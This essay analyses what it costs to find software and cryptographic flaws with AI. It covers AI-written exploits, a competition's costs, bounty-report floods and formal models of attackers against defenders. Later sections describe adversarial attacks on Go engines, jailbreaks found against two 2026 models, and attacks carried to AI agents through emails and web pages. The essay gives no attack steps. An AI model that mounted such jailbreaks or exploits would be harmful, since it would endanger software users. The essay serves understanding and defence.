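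If all 40 attempts had cost $2,000 each, the average cost per success, including the failures, would have been under $4,000. The human developers that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days per exploit, or about $26,000 at $200 an hour. The model's exploits seem to have cost less than a sixth as much. But the human developers' exploits had to work in the field, whereas these two depend on a setting that is off on most well-secured machines.

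In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not get past the kernel's other defences to exploit them. At $20 a scan, 3,000 scans would have cost $60,000 without producing a remote exploit. The model did better against FreeBSD, another operating system, where it took several hours to find a 17-year-old flaw and write an exploit that takes over a server from the internet. Carlini and colleagues give no price for that exploit or for the ones the model wrote for web browsers, which would be the closest match to what brokers buy.

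Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If the number of attempts was about the same, the attempts needed per success fell about ninetyfold in two months. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so a usable exploit would have taken more work.

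### What a competition paid per target

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had tested automated flaw-hunting a year earlier, in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). They searched 53 targets based on real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

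According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the AI systems in the contest found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reports this figure as the cost of finding and patching a vulnerability.

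DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 figure as the cost of one success at any of four tasks: proving a flaw, patching it, judging someone else's report, or linking related findings. Several teams could score for the same flaw. The presentation puts total spending at $359,000, and the cost per result varies widely depending on which results are counted.

| What the $359,000 pays for | Number | Cost of each |
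|---|---|---|
| One team's search of one target | 371 | $970 |
| A distinct flaw, planted or real | 72 | $5,000 |
| A real flaw | 18 | $19,900 |

The last row is probably too high for the cost of finding a real flaw, because the teams were competing mainly on planted flaws and seven systems searched the same code. The first two rows are probably too low for real software, because the organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on old ones and gave the teams ready-made programs for feeding test inputs to the code.

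Only $82,000 of the total was spent on language models. Most of the rest paid for conventional computing, such as running programs on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether they crash.

The 24 projects that Zhang and colleagues list contain about 9.6 million lines of code. By the Linux Foundation's formula and wages, rewriting them would cost about $1.6 billion, so the whole search cost 0.02% of that amount. The search cost excludes two years of work on the search systems. Adding the $8.5 million in prizes that the top three teams won raises the cost to about $123,000 for each of the 72 flaws. Later users won't have to pay for developing the systems, because the teams agreed to release them as open source.

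### An attack on a signature scheme

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack, developed with Mythos Preview, that uses a flaw in the mathematics of a security system rather than a mistake in its code. The target was HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. Researchers at Leiden University and elsewhere had designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition to choose new standards.

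Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of the attack at about $100,000 in model usage. Several copies of the model worked on it for 60 hours in total. One copy wrongly rejected the crucial idea, and another then made it work. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the work.

The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so criminals could not use the attack. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to provide the promised security, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com.

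Nobody has published what HAWK cost to design. If we suppose, for illustration, that it took ten person-years at $200,000 each, the attack cost 5% as much as the design. That ratio is far higher than those for operating systems, mainly because a mathematical design takes much less work than millions of lines of code.

### Who is the cheap attacker?

These prices apply to someone who already has a strong model or can rent one. The adversary that beat KataGo at Go played like a beginner, but Mythos Preview was among the most capable models in the world when it searched OpenBSD. Its search shows that finding a serious flaw can cost little, but not that a weak AI system can do it.

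Anthropic has not published what Mythos Preview cost to train, so the table assumes $1 billion, the higher of the two model costs used earlier for jailbreaks. It also assumes that rewriting OpenBSD would cost $500 million. One row divides the training cost in proportion to use, assuming customers buy $5 billion of usage over the model's life. Another assigns the full training cost to the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found with the model in its first month.

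| Training cost charged to the OpenBSD search | Discovery cost | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | 0.004% |
| In proportion to use | $24,000 | 0.005% |
| An equal share for each of 10,000 flaws | $120,000 | 0.02% |
| All of it | $1 billion | 200% |

The first row applies to a criminal with a subscription. The second may count some training costs twice, because the price of using a model presumably already covers part of them. The last row applies to someone who must first train an equally strong model, which would cost more than building the target. Even $1 billion understates the cost of becoming a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although much of that went to serving customers.

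Access can matter more than money. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so criminals could not buy a subscription. The twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, were to use it on their own software and on open-source software. Firms in China and Russia could not get it.

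### How fast cheaper models catch up

People without access to the best American models can use Chinese ones, some of which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier (cited in Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable Chinese model would have appeared between August and November 2026.

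That may be too early, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of other models. On ExploitBench, a US government test in which models write exploits for real flaws, it scored 57.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4. A model with half the score may need far more than twice the attempts on a hard target, or may fail however much is spent, as Opus 4.6 nearly did with Firefox.

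The price of using AI for a given task tends to fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach the score at each point in time. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

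Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. The table shows what the $20,000 OpenBSD search would cost over time at each of these rates.

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | $6,200 | $1,900 |
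| 13-fold | $1,500 | $120 |
| 24.5-fold | $820 | $33 |

The 13-fold rate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*), so it may not hold for finding flaws. The OpenBSD bill also included a thousand separate runs, and a better model might need fewer. But repeating the search on the fixed code would not find the same bug again. The table shows what the same amount of searching might cost, but finding the next flaw could cost more or less.

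AI also helps the people who write software. If it lowers the cost of writing new software and the cost of finding flaws at the same rate, the ratio of search cost to building cost will stay the same. The developers of older software such as OpenBSD have already done the work of building it, so the ratio falls as searching gets cheaper.

### Defenders run the same search

OpenBSD's developers could have paid for the thousand runs themselves, and in a sense Anthropic did it for them. A defender gets more out of such a search than an attacker, because all of the several dozen findings are worth fixing, while an attacker may have use for only one. But the defender also has to check each finding, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it.

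Checking a model's findings can cost more than the search that produced them. Suppose the OpenBSD search, which cost less than $20,000, produced 40 findings, and an expert paid $200 an hour took four hours to check each one. The checking would cost $32,000. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports by hand before sending them to developers. In 89% of 198 cases, the contractors confirmed the model's severity rating exactly.

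Verification can be an even greater problem in cryptography. For another $100,000, Mythos Preview took about a week to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. Two of Anthropic's researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in the result, partly because the attack is far too slow for anyone to run. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researchers could test it on a small key.

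An exploit needs less testing than a patch. Once an exploit takes over a test machine, the attacker doesn't need to check it further, and it doesn't matter to them whether it causes crashes elsewhere. A developer has to be more careful, because a bad patch can break the software for millions of customers.

### The wait for a patch

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Much of the delay was deliberate. Anthropic checked the most serious reports first and held others back to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Its initial funding also favoured searching. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The partners can also use the credits to write patches, but the credits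 don't pay volunteers to review those patches.

Attackers can also find a flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch, then write an exploit for machines that have not yet been updated. The two Linux exploits that cost under $1,000 and $2,000 started from this kind of public information, and Carlini and colleagues write that the same work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. After a defender has paid for the expensive search for a flaw, an attacker can thus be left with only the cheaper work of writing the exploit. Carlini and colleagues advise software makers to release fixes faster and users to turn on automatic updates.

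The largest companies seem to have kept up with fixing flaws so far. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used public records of about 177,000 vulnerabilities to compare the Glasswing firms with Chinese technology firms before and after the launch. The Glasswing firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws as they would have if they had followed the Chinese firms' trend, yet they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

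This evidence against a bottleneck is weaker than it seems. Companies usually disclose a flaw when they fix it, so unpatched flaws don't usually appear in the records. Partners found 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of which were still undisclosed at the time. Companies like Microsoft and Google can also move engineers to fixing flaws, which a project with two volunteers can't do.

### Bounty programmes fill up with reports

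A person with a chatbot can write a plausible bug report for a few cents, whether or not the bug exists. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that fewer than one in 20 of the reports the project received in 2025 described a real vulnerability.

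False reports can cost a developer more than the bounties. If checking a report takes one hour at $200 and only one report in twenty is real, each real flaw costs $4,000 in checking. When nine in ten are real, it costs about $220. Someone who sends 100 worthless reports bears almost none of this cost and may still hope for a payment. Ending the bounty removes that incentive, but also removes it for people who find real flaws.

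Good reports can cause a similar backlog if there are enough of them. In *AI floods security teams with findings*, Kara Sprague (2026), who runs HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes for other firms, argues that the advantage now depends on what a security team does after it receives a finding. HackerOne sells help with that, but the AES result and the unpatched Mythos findings also support the argument.

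Bounty hunters have also been competing with the companies' own AI. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code before the launch reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterwards. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, and were as likely as before to report something in a given month. They had no access to Mythos Preview, so they apparently moved to software it had not searched. This suggests that flaws in the Glasswing firms' products became harder for outsiders with ordinary tools to find, or at least to report first.

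### Have attackers or defenders gained more?

Mosk's results look good for defenders. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure.

But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.56%, almost as large a drop as the one Mosk measured. The firms removed many flaws that attackers might have found later, and the extra disclosures did not lead to extra attacks, but attackers still found as many usable flaws as before.

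Mosk's comparison also has weaknesses that could bias its results in either direction. Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese law restricts what Chinese firms and researchers may publish. Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practices changed around the launch, and a comparison with large firms elsewhere gave similar results. That second comparison had to stop in May because Anthropic widened access then.

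VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, found that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, July 2026). In Mosk's data, attackers exploit about 1% of all flaws within two or three months, so by this measure the flaws AI finds are about as attractive to attackers as any others. They may be more dangerous on average, because *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that they are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

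Attackers have also started to use AI to find flaws. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. In Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that for every exploit investigators can trace to AI, there are probably many more. This is plausible because a finished exploit may not show who or what wrote it, but for the same reason nobody can count these exploits.

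Attackers were faster than defenders even before they had models like Mythos Preview. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an estimate by Mandiant, Google's security firm, that attackers first exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released. The average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited. To protect the first victims of those flaws, defenders would have had to find the flaws earlier, because a faster patch would still have come too late.

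So far, the gains have gone mainly to the companies that Anthropic gave access first. Their customers benefit only after installing the updates, and Mosk could not observe whether they had. Bounty hunters have moved to the code of smaller companies without access, which helps those companies if they can fix the flaws reported to them. These companies also face attackers whose tools get cheaper every month.

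## Why might flaws stay cheap to find, and why might they run out?

Extra searching by companies with early access to Mythos Preview did not reduce the number of flaws that attackers exploited. Whether more searching eventually makes the next flaw expensive to find depends on how many flaws remain, how much they vary in difficulty, and how fast developers add new ones.

### One flaw against a million

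In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagines that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester would find each one only once in a billion hours. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, has 1,000 hours a year to look for a way into the British Army's computers. Brian, who defends them, has 10 million hours a year.

In Anderson's example, a product has a million bugs, and a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, tests for 10 million hours a year and finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance he has missed Paddy's. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10%, but his own inputs give the lower figures, which strengthen his argument.) To have a 90% chance of finding Paddy's bug, Brian would need 2.3 billion hours, or 230 years at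 his current rate.

Anderson considered how Brian, the defender, might overcome his disadvantage. Even if only 1% of bugs affected security, Paddy, the attacker, could recruit 100 helpers and still use far fewer hours than Brian. A single change, such as a better compiler, might remove a class of bugs. The maker could also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that companies would do this soon, because it would make work harder for the outside developers whose applications attract customers.

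The example assumes that every bug is equally hard to find, so Paddy and Brian are unlikely to find the same ones. If some bugs are much easier to find than others, both will tend to find the easy ones, and Brian will usually find them first.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the idea that defence means leaving no flaws to find. A sandbox can force an attacker to chain several flaws together, and monitoring can catch an intruder before much harm is done. The benefit of extra layers depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose each of three layers takes 100 attempts to beat. An attacker who can work on them one at a time needs 300 attempts, while one who has to beat all three at once and learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs a million.

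### Rare situations and more places to attack

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Adam Gleave and his colleagues at FAR.AI, argues that the problem is worse for machine learning than for ordinary software. It says that no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack, while ordinary software had improved enough that most attackers could no longer find a way to take over a major operating system remotely. The claim about machine learning has held up fairly well. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's tests in 2026, but other researchers found jailbreaks for both.

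One reason flaws might stay easy to find is that training mostly rewards good average performance. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the ring attack, KataGo's developer David Wu estimates that large rings of stones whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of games. If an engine lost all of those games and then learned to win them, its overall win rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training therefore does little to correct the mistake, but an attacker can try to set up a ring in every game.

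FAR.AI chose Go because it expected Go engines to be unusually hard to exploit, since the aim of the game is to beat an opponent and the engines search ahead before they move. General-purpose AI systems have more to defend, because an AI agent may read emails, web pages and images, any of which can carry an attack, while a Go engine receives only moves. In *Exploitable by Default*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave points out that people keep giving these systems access to more things, so it is little comfort that defenders might just about secure a Go engine.

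In its essay, FAR.AI gives a 20% chance that someone solves the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that this happens afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never does. "Solved" here means only that nobody can in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI also acknowledges that greater ability often makes a system more robust, and that many of today's failures may come from incompetence and disappear as systems improve.

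### Why each new flaw takes more searching

Flaws might instead run out, because every fix removes one and searchers find the easy ones first. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how quickly the remaining flaws get harder to find. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs until one makes it crash. They collected more than four processor-years of data on almost 300 open-source programs.

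Doubling the number of machines let them find the same flaws in half the time. But finding more flaws within a fixed time was far more expensive, because the number found grew only with the logarithm of the number of machines:

flaws found = a + b × log₂(machines)

Each doubling of the number of machines therefore finds the same number of additional flaws, b. If b is 1, finding ten more flaws takes about 1,000 times as many machines.

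Each doubling of the search finds about the same number of new flaws, which Böhme and Falk explain by the enormous variation in how likely a random input is to trigger each flaw. In their simulation, almost any search finds the easiest flaws, while the hardest are billions of times less likely to be triggered. Each doubling of difficulty contains about as many flaws as the last, so doubling the search brings one more of these groups within reach. The rule does not hold if all the flaws are equally hard to find or only one is left.

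The results for larger fleets are estimates, calculated by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn with no overhead. Real fleets would do worse, so finding new flaws would cost even more.

The rule favours a defender who searches first. Suppose Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it runs the same search on 2.5 million and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker with the same tools would need 250 million machines to find another five in the same time. Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding even one with 5 million machines at about 15% or less. That looks too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which gives a slightly better than even chance. The attacker would still need twice as many machines as Google to get that chance.

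But this applies only while both sides use the same tool. Security researchers who commented on the paper pointed out that a better fuzzer can cut the cost of finding a flaw by orders of magnitude. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each better tool exposes flaws that earlier ones could not reach, and that the total is finite but far from exhausted. AISLE is a security company with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic's search of FFmpeg supports it, because the model found flaws that years of fuzzing had missed.

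### Did OpenBSD's flaws become rarer?

Fuzzing experiments last hours or months, but people search real software for decades. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate is constant, patching does little to reduce the number of flaws left to find.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested whether flaws run out in OpenBSD. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the version in which each first appeared. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a fitted curve, they estimated that the time between reports rose from about 20 days to 42, and that people had found about 68% of the older flaws by the end.

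The drop in reports is too large to attribute to chance, but it could partly reflect less searching. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell with the number of fixes, so a drop in fixes there doesn't necessarily mean that flaws had become harder to find.

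The 68% estimate is more doubtful than the decline itself. The fitted curve is logarithmic, like the one for fuzzing, so it never levels off at a total. The 27-year-old bug that Anthropic's model found in 2026 was also in OpenBSD, unreported, for most of the study period.

The other 53 flaws came with later versions, and Ozment and Schechter found no clear sign that newer code had fewer flaws per line. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Old code can become safer while each release adds new flaws.

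### When both sides search harder

AI increases how much searching both attackers and defenders can afford. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both sides increase their effort together. In their model, a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker's discoveries are useful only if the defender has missed them, so the expected number of usable flaws is

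S = A × (N − D) / N

for A and D up to N. The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, the overlap grows faster than the attacker's discoveries. Howe and colleagues' finding that attackers gain when both sides double their compute would fit the early part of this pattern.

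The later part of the search is less reassuring if the attacker needs only one flaw. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the average number of flaws that only the attacker has found doesn't fall below one until the defender has found about nine. With 1,000 flaws, the defender has to find about 999.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the pattern. A defender who finds a flaw must be able to neutralise it, and with enough effort the defender must be able to find essentially all of them. With less effort, some flaws must remain open, and one open flaw must be enough for a meaningful attack. AI systems may not meet the first two conditions. The hardened Go engines still lost occasional games to adversaries they had trained against, and nobody knows how many ways there are to jailbreak a language model.

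Where defenders cannot close every gap, more effort on both sides may help the attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missile defence, if each interceptor sometimes misses, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. A safeguard that misses a fixed share of attacks lets more through as attackers make more attempts, much as in the missile example.

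Automated flaw-hunting will probably help attackers first and defenders later. If both sides use similar tools, though, the flaws they find will overlap more, which helps defenders from the start. Defenders will also gain the later advantage only if they find flaws faster than developers add them, and the basic model behind this prediction includes no new flaws.

### A stock of flaws that releases refill

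A small invented model can include both differences in difficulty and new releases. A product starts with 40 flaws in four groups of ten. Finding a particular flaw takes an average of $1,000 of searching in the easiest group, $10,000 in the next, then $100,000 and $1 million. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. If n flaws remain in a group where each costs c, a search finds n/c of them per dollar, so the next flaw from any group costs an average of

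1 ÷ (n₁/c₁ + n₂/c₂ + n₃/c₃ + n₄/c₄)

After the defender has spent E, about n × e^(−E/c) flaws remain in each group.

The first flaw costs about $90 to find. After the defender has spent $10,000, the next one costs $2,100. After $100,000 it costs $22,000, and after $1 million it costs $270,000. Each tenfold increase in spending finds about ten more flaws, as in the fuzzing experiments. Over this range, an attacker can find the next flaw for only about a fifth to a quarter of what the defender has already spent. That share rises when few of the hardest-to-find flaws are left. After the defender has spent $5 million, the next flaw costs about $15 million, three times as much.

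In the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The model also adds a long stretch in between where extra spending changes very little. If the attacker and defender each spend $1,000, the attacker finds about 3.3 flaws that the defender has missed. The number is still 3.2 at $100,000 each, then falls to 2.3 at $1 million and to almost zero at $10 million.

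Now suppose the defender spends $100,000 on searching in each round. In one version of the model, the code never changes. In the other, a release between rounds adds one new flaw to each group. The table shows how much it costs to find the next flaw at the end of a round.

| Rounds of searching | Code never changes | Each release adds four flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| 2 | $46,000 | $38,000 |
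| 5 | $148,000 | $64,000 |
| 10 | $271,000 | $66,000 |
| 20 | $739,000 | $66,000 |

The cost of finding a flaw keeps rising if the code never changes, but it levels off at about $65,000 if new code is released regularly, because the defender then finds only as many flaws as the developers add. A larger budget would raise that level, to about $1.7 million at $1 million a round.

These costs apply only after the defender has searched the new code. Right after a release that hasn't been searched, the next flaw costs about $900 to find, whether the defender spends $100,000 or $1 million a round, because the release has added an easy one. Developers can avoid this by searching the code before they release it, so that attackers don't get a chance to find the cheap flaws first.

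A better tool can help either side. If it makes all searching ten times cheaper, the cost of finding the next flaw falls at once from $65,000 to $6,500. If the defender also uses the tool and keeps spending $100,000 a round, that cost climbs to about $170,000 over the next few releases. But the tool may also bring within reach another ten flaws that used to cost $10 million each to find and now cost $1 million. If releases keep adding flaws of that difficulty too, the cost settles at about $65,000 again, and the defender gains no lasting benefit from the tool.

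The model assumes that every fix works, costs nothing and reaches all users immediately, which favors the defender. It also assumes that each fix removes only one flaw, which can understate what a defender can do. A compiler that prevents memory errors, or training that teaches an AI system a general principle, could remove a large share of the flaws at once.

### Systems designed to cost more to break than to build

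Cryptographers try to make breaking a system cost far more than building or using it. AES, a widely used cipher, has a version with 2^128 possible keys. An attacker who tries them one by one needs about 1.7 × 10^38 guesses on average. Even at a billionth of a billionth of a dollar per guess, the search would cost over a million times the world's yearly economic output. Lengthening the key by one bit doubles this cost and hardly affects the user.

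That calculation covers only guessing. For most ciphers in use, nobody has proved that no mathematical shortcut exists, and people trust them largely because experts have looked for one and failed. HAWK had survived two years of such review before an AI model found a shortcut for about $100,000. So the price of breaking a cipher can suddenly fall by many orders of magnitude, while the price of the next software bug usually changes in smaller steps.

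Attackers can also avoid the mathematics. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, let them read secret keys from a server's memory. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, compares research on attacking machine learning with codebreaking research in the 1990s. He warns that elaborate mathematical attacks make good academic papers, but attackers will probably get into most systems through insecure software.

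Formal verification tries to remove mistakes from the software itself. Developers write an exact description of what a program should do, then produce a computer-checked proof that the code matches it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 9,000 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, far more than writing the kernel took. The proof rules out whole classes of flaw, such as the memory errors that made up most of Anthropic's findings, so an attacker won't find them however long they search.

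This is close to Anderson's idea of a small, trustworthy core, and size is the main obstacle to using it more widely. If the effort grew only in proportion to the number of lines, verifying the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would take about 90,000 person-years.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) also connects the practical search for flaws to a theoretical limit. No single method can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever finish. For similar reasons, no method can find every flaw in every program. Developers get around this by writing a particular program so that a proof is feasible.

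A proof also depends on its assumptions. If the description of the program omits something important, the code can match it and still be unsafe. The seL4 proof assumes the hardware works as described, but in 2018 researchers revealed flaws in common processors, including one called Spectre, that could leak secrets from correctly written programs. A secure kernel also cannot stop an application from giving away data it has permission to read.

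The nearest equivalent for neural networks is certified robustness, a guarantee that small enough changes to an input will not alter the output. FAR.AI's essay cites DensePure, a leading method in 2022 for protecting systems that label images. For very small changes to the pixels, DensePure guaranteed a correct label on 77.8% of images, while the best unprotected system correctly labelled 91.0% of unaltered images. When the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to a person, the guaranteed figure fell to 54.6%.

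Even a perfect score would cover only small changes of that one type, so an attacker could still rotate the image or put a sticker on the object. Language models are even harder to verify, because a proof requires an exact description of what the model must never do, and nobody has written one for "help someone build a weapon". However, developers can verify ordinary software around the model, such as a sandbox that limits what it can access.

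### A few bugs in Go engines, or an endless field?

After people learned to beat the Go engine KataGo with rings of stones, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* considered two possible explanations. KataGo might almost understand which groups are safe, apart from one or two bugs that extra training could remove. Or it might have "a huge field of miscalibrations", so that someone could always train another adversary however many problems the developers fixed.

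Wu's first results suggested that the flaws might run out. Two months after he added rings to KataGo's training, the engine judged many of them much more accurately and was still improving. But new adversaries beat later versions, and training them required no more new compute as the fixes accumulated. If KataGo had only a few flaws, the next one should have become much harder to find.

The number of flaws depends on what counts as one. A human player would see a single misunderstanding behind all the ring attacks, but KataGo's developers have had to fix each variation separately. Correcting that misunderstanding would not stop the gift attack, which does not use rings.

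The evidence so far fits a system with many flaws better than one with only one or two, but it can't show that the supply is endless. If there were 100 equally difficult variations and each round of training fixed one, then after nine rounds the next would take only about 10% more effort to find. Luck in a single training run can easily hide an increase that small.
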